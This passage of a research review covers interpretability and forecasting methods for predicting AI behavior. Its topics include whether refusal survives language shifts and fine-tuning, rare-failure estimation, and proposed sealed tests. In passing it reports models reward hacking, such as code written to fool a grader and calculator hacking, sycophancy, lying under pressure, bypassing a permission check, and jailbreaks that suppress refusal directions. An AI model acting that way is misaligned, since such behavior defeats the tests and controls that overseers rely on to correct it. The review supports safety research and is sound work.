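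The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Edits that had changed it by 50 points or more counted as true cases, and those that had changed it by 15 or less counted as false. The false cases were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

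Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in sentences; and a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier tests where an agent had to uncover a habit deliberately trained into a model. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 cases for three forecasting agents.

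| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also failed to help on a second model, Qwen3 8B. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls and more tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped.

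### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer in 16% of the cases where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't. Some of these changes were improvements. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimizing it. The tool's output suggested that Gemma had memorized this explanation, which helped the agent see that the surrounding text hadn't caused it.

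In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned toward the right answer.

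Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the tools' outputs, which usually mention both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not that one causes the other. In 479 cases where the edit did change the behavior, the autoencoder's output included the causal link only three times (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared in 47% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior and 30% of those where it didn't, but adding them to a forecast made from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001. This is close to the limiting case in Zhong and colleagues' theorem, where a readout that repeats what behavior already shows can't improve a forecast.

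Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behavior. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Where someone has already noticed the behavior, this weakens a common defense of these tools, which is that they suggest explanations for people to test even if the tools can't confirm those explanations. It doesn't affect a discovery like the "@@" marker that disrupted Claude's line breaks, because there was no strange behavior to describe until the researchers had looked inside the model.

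### Does this apply to safety audits?

Anthropic uses similar tools to audit new models before release. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not apply to such audits. Most of the behaviors they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. An audit is more likely to investigate behavior like writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation in the activations. Auditors can also focus on the few cases where a tool produces something specific and surprising, while the test averaged over all cases.

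Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, for instance whether it knew that it was hiding something, and no edit to the prompt can settle that directly. Detecting such a state may be valuable even if it doesn't help predict anything. Karvonen and colleagues add, however, that these findings often imply a prediction. For example, a report that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from interpretability tools as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them with an intervention.

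These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in audits. Auditors are also less likely to notice a mistake, because they use the tools mainly where no other method can check the answer.

### Training a model to report on itself

A model trained to predict its own behavior might use its internals without anyone having to interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and these models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC. But when they trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict one of the two, using the same facts about it, the model predicting itself did no better than the other. They found no sign that it had useful private access to its own workings.

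*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used some data from the same system, reports the opposite. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B an additional role, an observer that answers questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role has done or will do. On tests for problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the conversation and 0.796 for activation oracles. Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps.

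That last comparison is less decisive because the two outside models' low scores may partly reflect training that transferred badly. They did much worse than the outside reader that had received no such training. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside reader's 0.822. Most of the tests also involved replies that the assistant had already given, so they measured detection more than forecasting.

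### Rehearsing a release

The main competing method uses only behavior, not activations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had new models answer the latest message, and counted the misbehavior. They forecast misbehavior rates for three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

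The forecast sizes were less reliable. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about one twenty-first of the real rate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation used a different system to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Tools are also hard to imitate realistically, because their results often depend on things outside the conversation. The simulation did not clearly beat reusing the previous model's rates. The average result slightly favored the simulation before the team corrected a transcription error in one category, and slightly favored the old rates afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant.

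Simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The researchers showed this only in retrospect, but the search didn't require anyone to suspect the behavior. No interpretability method has a comparable result for a misbehavior that reached so many users.

Outsiders can run a weaker version on public conversations. Its predictions differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent data, and it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

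The method relies on past conversations, so it provides little evidence about how a model will behave in a language that hardly anyone has used with the product, or with a new ability such as operating a browser.

### What would reconcile the results

The researchers knew more beforehand in the two successes than in the failure. Li and colleagues had two candidate rules, and Huang and colleagues had at least a partial account of the model's method. In the failure, Karvonen and colleagues' agents had to find a cause that could be anywhere in a long conversation. Lee and colleagues think a full understanding of a model might allow forecasts in unfamiliar conditions, but they concede that detecting generalization failures remains a significant challenge for current interpretability.

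The methods also had different access to the model. Counterfactual simulation involves changing activations and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues allowed their agents only to read activations, because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Value probing, which makes forecasts without intervening, was the weaker of Huang and colleagues' two techniques. Activations may therefore contain the causal link even though reading them is a poor way to find it. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the link may lie in the model's weights or circuits, which their three tools don't examine.

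Karvonen and colleagues also used stronger baselines. They compared their methods with some of the most capable language models available, which read the whole conversation, while Huang and colleagues compared theirs with the model's confidence and other probes. A language model that capable can easily tell whether a price lies between two limits, so it would probably have beaten every method Huang and colleagues tried on that task.

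Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the two studies' conditions. They could add a capable reader to Huang and colleagues' comparison, using questions the reader can't work out for itself. They could also repeat Karvonen and colleagues' test on behavior whose mechanism is partly understood, letting the agents intervene on the original prompt but not run the edited one. If the tools then helped, the earlier failure would seem to have come from a lack of knowledge or access. If they still didn't help, activations probably add little to a good reading of the text, at least for that kind of behavior. Refusal would be a sensible behavior to start with, since researchers have already mapped some of the parts involved.

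## What would a predictive theory of safety transfer need?

To predict where refusal will fail, a forecaster would need to know not only which parts of a model produce refusal, but also how close the model usually comes to complying and how far a new kind of input would push it toward complying. A toy model of refusal illustrates this.

### The margin

Suppose a language model computes a safety signal $s(x)$ for each request $x$ and refuses when the signal exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The excess

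$$m(x) = s(x) - \tau$$

is the margin. The model refuses when the margin is positive and complies when it is negative.

As a made-up example, suppose the margin for harmful requests in English is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The share of requests that get through is then $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.1%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If a shift lowers the mean by 2.5 and doesn't change the standard deviation, the share rises to $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%.

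| Drop in mean margin | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 31% |
| 3 | 50% |

Systems that do similarly well in English can therefore fail at very different rates after a shift. A second system with a mean margin of 4 would let through about 0.003% of harmful requests. On a test of 500 requests, both would probably look almost perfect. After the same shift, the first would let through 31% and the second about 7%. Measuring the margins beforehand would have shown which system was closer to failing.

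The obvious way to find out that the shift lowers the mean by 2.5 is to run harmful requests in, say, Khmer and measure the signal. But a developer who can do that could also let the model reply and read what it says. Measuring the margin would therefore add little for a common failure, though it would still help with failures too rare to appear in a sample.

A theory is therefore worth having only if it predicts the drop for shifts nobody has tried. It must also be fairly accurate. If the true drop is 2.5 and the forecast is off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the predicted failure rate could be anywhere from 16% to 50%.

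### What has to go into the forecast

The theory would first have to identify which mechanism safety training selected. The margin in Khmer, for example, depends on whether the model learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only those in English.

The theory would then have to take a description of a shift, such as "translation into Khmer" or "the request arrives as a picture", and predict how much the signal would change. The match between languages that Li, Yong and Bach measured by bilingual retrieval is an early attempt at this, although it doesn't give the size of the drop in a refusal signal.

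The theory would also need to explain how the signal becomes behavior, and a single threshold is probably too simple. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks suppress a harmfulness direction and others a refusal direction, before the model writes anything. Different classes of attack occupy separate regions of the plane defined by these two directions. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that post-training mostly strengthens the writing of refusals, not the recognition of harm.

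A model that recognizes 99% of harmful requests and refuses 99% of those it recognizes will refuse about 98% overall. If a shift halved the refusal rate for recognized requests but left recognition unchanged, the model would refuse about 49%, while a probe for harmfulness would show no change. The models Aziz and colleagues studied failed in roughly this way in low-resource languages.

Finally, the theory would need explicit limits on where it applies. Some attention heads in Li and colleagues' bracket models changed roles on new inputs, so a forecast that assumed fixed roles would have been wrong there. Without a way to recognize such cases, a forecaster would have no reason to doubt the forecast.

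No existing theory does all of this for refusal. Several do part of it, or do it for something simpler.

### A fourth-power law for fine-tuning

Perhaps the most ambitious theory so far concerns fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights instead of its inputs. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety. This is puzzling if safety depends on a few directions among billions of weights. Two unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly always almost perpendicular, so an update learned from mathematics problems should almost always miss the ones that matter for safety.

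They define safety loss as the average fall in the log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. For a small change in weights $\Delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's outputs respond to a move in each direction. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the model starts with ideal behavior on the safety examples, and they later relax this. The result then depends on three conditions:

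- $F$ is large in only a few directions, so safety is sensitive to those and almost indifferent to the rest.
- The first fine-tuning gradient $g$ has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions.

After training time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term has no component along the sensitive directions, but the second does, because it describes how the gradient turns. Movement along those directions therefore grows as $t^2$. The loss grows as the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$.

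Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the theorem's lower bound on the loss by 16, but the bound holds only early in training. If the first gradient already pointed along the sensitive directions, the loss would grow as $t^2$, so doubling the time would multiply it by 4.

This could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. Suppose the mean margin in the illustrative model falls in proportion to the movement along the sensitive directions. It is then down by 0.5 after 50 steps and by 2 after 100, and the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 0.6% to 16%, even though the weights have not changed abruptly.

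The law also requires the terms omitted from the formula for the loss to be small, and the written proof doesn't establish this. These terms can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved, and that distance grows in proportion to $t$. They can therefore be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

The experiments don't test the fourth power either. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to check that $F$ is large in only a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets. For each change in weights, they computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the change lies along the sensitive directions. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

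When they updated all the weights, the score mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones. For example, Llama's harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 3.65 after training on bad medical advice but only to 1.38 after training on 100 mathematics problems, and the overlap was larger for the medical advice. The clear exception was a set of 100 harmless examples that He, Xia and Henderson had used gradients to select. Training on these raised harmfulness to 3.70, but the overlap looked much like that of the safe datasets. The score was also not clearly related to harmfulness under LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

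A developer can compute the score only after fine-tuning, because it requires the change in weights, although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk in advance. Knowing how fast the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions would allow an earlier forecast, but Springer and colleagues say that calculating this still takes an impractical amount of compute.

### Or does fine-tuning disrupt the last step?

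*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It argues that safety training teaches a model to route its existing representation of harm toward a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output but leaves the representation mostly intact.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B received extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the share answered to between 60% and 86%. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage in five of six comparisons, but the models still answered more than half of the requests. Conflicting examples therefore worsen the failure but aren't necessary for it.

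These rates are surprisingly high, given that 100 random harmless examples raised the rate to only 13% in He, Xia and Henderson's earlier experiment on Llama 2. The model, the number of passes through the data and the learning rate could all contribute to the difference, and neither theory predicts its size. A forecast that considers the dataset but ignores the training settings could be badly wrong.

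Guo and colleagues also measured a real version of the margin. At each layer, they took the model's highest score for a word that begins a refusal and subtracted its highest score for a word that begins a compliant answer. In the safety-trained Llama, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative.

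They then copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the margin, but the model computes its output scores directly from that layer, so copying it should restore nearly everything wherever the damage is. Copying earlier layers is a more informative test, and it restored less, which suggests that much of the damage comes late.

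The researchers also found that the Fisher matrix for safety became about a hundred times smaller after safety training, and that its largest value in one part of the last layer then grew 11.2-fold after harmless fine-tuning. They see this growth as the source of the fragility. But they computed the matrix from gradients on examples from the safety training data, which shrink when a model has learned the answers and grow when it starts to forget them. The growth could therefore partly reflect the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

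The repairs are stronger evidence for their view. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one Llama model, starting the reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. Such small changes probably wouldn't work if the model had lost its representation of harm.

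The two accounts could both be right, since the sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues describe may lie mainly in the last layers. Measuring safety loss and the margin at each layer after every few steps of the same training run would test both. Guo and colleagues explain why a failure is easy to reverse, and Springer and colleagues explain why it might accelerate, but neither group can yet predict the failure rate that training on a new dataset would produce.

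### Choosing the data that selects a mechanism

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) addresses which mechanism training selects. It starts with a desired structure and works out which training data should produce it, whereas interpretability usually starts with a trained model and works out its structure.

Their measurements, called susceptibilities, describe how an internal quantity responds when the mix of training data changes slightly. If $d\mu$ is the change in a list of internal quantities, $dh$ is the change in the data mix, and $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, then

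$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The first equation predicts the effect of a change in data. The second gives the smallest change in data that should produce a desired effect. Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, the nearest thing to an inverse when $\chi$ has none.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the training tokens most closely connected with this circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. They then trained new models, varying how much weight those tokens had in training. Giving the tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner.

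The second experiment is closer to the problem of safety training. It used Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which the equal-count rule and the nested rule fit the training data equally well. Bayesian theory suggests that between two such solutions, learning favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ means, roughly, that many small changes to the weights leave the solution working. For $n$ training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of solution A over solution B is approximately

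$$(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

Data that raises $\lambda$ for one rule should therefore push training toward the other. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two kinds of string that affected the rules differently. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them. Both rules label all of these strings false, so adding them to the training data doesn't reveal which rule is intended.

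They trained 100 new models on each dataset and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. A model scores near 1 if it follows the nested rule and near 0 if it follows the equal-count rule.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the first was nearly total, but the predicted mechanism held for only one of them. The "almost nested" strings raised $\lambda$ for the nested rule, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised it for the equal-count rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for the nested one. The researchers suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for the equations, which describe very small changes. Because a forecast can come true for the wrong reason, someone who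 checked only the scores would have trusted this one too much.

Applying the method to refusal would be much harder. The researchers knew both rules in advance and had models that had learned each one. A safety team would have to test models in other languages to find some that refuse in every language and some that refuse only in English. The results would then be most useful for choosing data for the next model.

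### Predicting failure from what is easy to compute

The best example of a theory that predicts failures before training comes from outside safety. It concerns length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in the training data. Transformers only sometimes manage this. For instance, they can learn to copy short strings but fail on longer ones that contain repeated parts.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program can solve it. RASP-L is a programming language that permits only operations transformers perform easily. Huang, Yang and colleagues formalized and proved a version of this conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024).

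They imagine a series of transformers with longer and longer context windows. For each window length, the training procedure picks nearly the simplest transformer that gives correct answers on all inputs up to half that length. Their measure of simplicity counts layers and attention heads, and penalizes large weights and any attention between distant positions that short inputs haven't required. If a single set of operations can solve the task at every length, the procedure eventually finds transformers that are correct over the whole window.

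The theory therefore meets three of the requirements for a theory of safety transfer. It identifies the solution that training will select, relates a specific shift to success or failure, and defines the tasks for which the guarantee holds. It does this from the task and the architecture, without examining a trained network.

Later tests have supported it. Researchers now often use a related language called C-RASP, whose programs work mainly by counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognize patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers stayed accurate on patterns that C-RASP can express and got steadily worse on the others. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as "highly predictive" of success across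 earlier experiments.

The theory's limits are also clear. Researchers can say how much they have proved and for which tasks, which nobody can yet do for refusal. The guarantee assumes an idealized training procedure and "sufficiently long" training inputs, which could be far too long to use in practice. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, in the general case, no algorithm can learn transformers that generalize to all lengths. It adds that in practice success is always partial, for example from length 50 to length 150. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) exponentially improves the bound on the number of training examples for two restricted classes of task.

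A similar argument might work for safety if safety training tends to select the simplest rule given what the model learned in pretraining. If pretraining has produced one strong harmfulness feature that many languages share, then "refuse harmful requests" is simpler than "refuse harmful requests in English", and refusal should transfer to other languages. If each language has its own feature, the English-only rule may be simpler. This is only a conjecture, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request, as there is for correctly nested brackets, let alone a proof of which computations can recognize one.

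### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even a perfectly measured average margin is not enough to give the failure rate, which also depends on the shape of the distribution. The illustrative model assumed a normal distribution, and there is good reason to doubt that. If the mean stays at 3 and the standard deviation at 1, but the distribution has heavier tails, such as Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, the share of harmful requests that get through is 0.7% instead of 0.1% before the shift, and 23% instead of 31% after it.

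Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the normality assumption in a simpler setting. They estimated how often a small transformer would choose a particular token when given random text of a certain kind, such as Spanish words or Python code. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured these with about 4 billion samples, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

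One method measured the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, fitted a normal curve to the gaps, and used the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would score highest. This is almost exactly the margin model, and it did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

A second method did better by splitting the activations from each run into two parts and recombining parts from different runs, which gave billions of artificial cases. The best methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. To correct for the search, they weighted each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of the input and $q(x)$ is its probability under the search. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same correction to harmful replies. It steers a model's activations to make harmful replies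 more common, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

Search doesn't help when failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed so that finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible. Estimating the probability of that output is still easy, because the outputs behave as if they were random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use activations, even though search worked better in their experiments.

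Such methods have since improved. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start from ordinary activations, move them step by step toward the region where the model outputs the rare token, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. They also replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one. In their tuning experiments, the normal version typically had about five times the error. Their method was less biased than the recombination method. But because the recombination method tends to overestimate, it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates.

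Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go further by not running any inputs through the network. They start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution's average, spread and finer features. On networks with four hidden layers, this was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

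The margin model calls for this kind of calculation. To forecast the effect of a shift, one would change the description of the inputs and recalculate, without needing examples of the failure. So far, Wu and colleagues have shown this to work only for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Nobody knows how to write down the distribution of harmful requests in Khmer, or how to do the calculation for a trained language model.

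### How to run a fair test

Sealed forecasts would show whether a theory of safety transfer works. The test could use several models with public weights and about 40 shifts that nobody has tried on them. The shifts could include languages, new file formats, tools, fine-tuning datasets and reversible rewritings of text like those of Li, Sovrano and colleagues. The organizers should invent some of them after the forecasters have settled on a method, so that the forecasters cannot find the answers in published results.

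The rules about access matter most. Forecasters should get the model's weights, harmful requests in plain English, a description of each shift and some harmless text in the shifted form, but they should not run harmful requests in the shifted form. They could then measure how the shift moves the activations for harmless text, apply the same movement to the activations for harmful English requests, and calculate the new margins. This method would fail if the shift affects harmful text differently. For fine-tuning, forecasters would get the dataset and the training settings but not the finished model.

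For each shift, a team would submit a failure rate with an interval, or declare the shift outside the scope of its theory. A third party would hold the forecasts until the organizers had run perhaps 500 harmful requests per shift, enough to measure a rate near 31% to within about 2 points (one standard error). Preregistration is starting to appear in related work. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) preregistered an analysis of how the computing needed to defend text classifiers grows with their size, and found that keeping attacks below a 10% success rate took computing that grew roughly as size to the power 0.60. That analysis used data that was already public, whereas a sealed forecast would be about results that don't exist yet.

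Scoring needs some care when rates are low. Wu and Hilton used a score that depends only on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the forecast $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A forecast ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, which seems about right for safety. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the organizers could use Parulekar and Liu's adjustable version, which is designed to stay finite. They should decide in advance how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates, since this can change the winner.

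The theory would then have to beat several simple forecasts:

- the failure rate stays the same as in English;
- it equals the average for earlier shifts of the same kind;
- it follows the amount of pretraining text in the language, where that applies;
- it matches the estimate of a capable language model that reads the description of the shift and the same harmless examples.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability of a bad reply to each test question to forecast the worst risk across a much larger number of questions. The method assumes that future questions will resemble past ones, so it should do well on mild shifts and poorly on strange ones.

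The organizers should count each family of related shifts, rather than each language, as one independent case. They should also publish scores for the shifts that teams declared out of scope, using fallback forecasts the teams submitted at the start. Otherwise a team could look accurate by declining every difficult shift.

Success in this test would count as an extension, because the organizers choose the shifts and already suspect that refusal may weaken under them. A second round could look for advance discoveries by letting each team propose a kind of failure that nobody has reported and predict its rate from the model's internals. Before testing these predictions, the organizers would ask several language models and human experts to list the failures they expect in the same model, and a proposal on any of those lists would not count.

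## Why do researchers disagree about whether such a theory is feasible?

Nobody has yet run a test like that on refusal, so researchers judge from indirect evidence whether a theory is feasible. They disagree about whether networks are simple enough to predict, whether a prediction must rest on true causes, how complete an explanation must be, and whether experiments on specially trained models apply to ordinary ones.

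### Terabytes of weights, a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections between them. Scientists usually study these systems through higher-level patterns, as meteorologists study the weather without following individual molecules.

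Their best argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. If an explanation that short could capture what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and these will tend to be the odd cases that follow no simple rule, where the risks often are.

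They also cite explanations that failed on new data and would have led a forecaster to wrong predictions there. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

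The compression argument counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out forecasting a single number, such as how often the model will refuse in Khmer. Meteorologists forecast rain from equations for pressure, temperature and wind, without tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott might well agree, because they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and think such patterns are often enough to predict how a complex system will behave. They object to building explanations up from neurons and circuits.

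Working at the higher level doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. The harmfulness directions of Aziz and colleagues are patterns across many neurons, and they stayed strong in some languages where the models complied.

### Can anything beat running the model?

A more radical objection is that an AI agent acting in the world may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without working through every day in between, but an irreducible system allows no such shortcut. Some scientists think ecosystems are irreducible. If AI agents are too, studying an agent's internals would predict its behavior no faster than running it in the same environment. Simplified models could still give reliable forecasts, but mostly rough ones, such as whether some quantity will rise or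 fall. People who make this argument point to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to model the brain in detail, which they think made little progress toward that goal.

The argument relies on an analogy, since nobody has shown that language models are irreducible. It also concerns the computation needed to find out how a model replies to a given input, which is rarely the developer's main problem. One reply takes little computation, but the developer may not know which inputs to try, or may be unable to try enough of them to catch a rare failure. A system whose details are unpredictable can also have predictable averages, such as the temperature of a gas. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculated such averages for simple random networks far more efficiently than by running them on samples, so shortcuts exist for at least some networks.

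Irreducibility is a more serious worry for an agent that works on a task for days, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Predicting its first reply accurately may be of little help in predicting how the task will end.

### The case for optimism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that models are opaque but thinks researchers can change that. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he attributes the difficulty of predicting harmful behavior to people's ignorance of the mechanisms inside models. He writes that people can currently discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, but that looking inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will diagnose problems reliably, like an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

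Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering on similar grounds. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so they have to study the trained network to learn what those mechanisms are. Understanding these mechanisms would help people control and monitor models better.

Amodei points to how much researchers have already found. They identified over 30 million features in one Claude model, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make this about 3% of the total at most. They also traced some of the steps in a model's reasoning, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams worked out what it was, some with the help of interpretability tools. These are advances in describing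 and diagnosing models, but none is a forecast of how a model would respond to a kind of input nobody had tried.

Cammarata (2026) makes a newer argument for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea called superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks they misread the evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

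testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire's work, praises it but regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished designs. The reply also quotes an early paper in the field, which hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built.

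Knowing what each neuron does doesn't achieve that by itself. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The progression makes sense in hindsight, but a researcher who had labeled the neuron "iy" early in training would have had trouble guessing what it would respond to next.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would have good reason to change their minds if researchers using accounts built from neurons and circuits repeatedly won sealed forecasting contests on large models, including contests with strange inputs. Optimists should worry if researchers explain a growing share of neurons without getting better at forecasting.

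### A barometer doesn't cause the storm

Some researchers think a forecast is most likely to hold after a shift if it is based on the parts of a model that produce the behavior. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that developers who understand why a safety method works can better judge which changes would break it, and may get a warning before it fails. The post compares working without this understanding to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Huang and colleagues' results support this view, because a causal method gave the best forecasts on most shifts.

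Other researchers care mainly about whether an internal sign is reliable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Researchers can train a probe without showing that what it detects causes anything.

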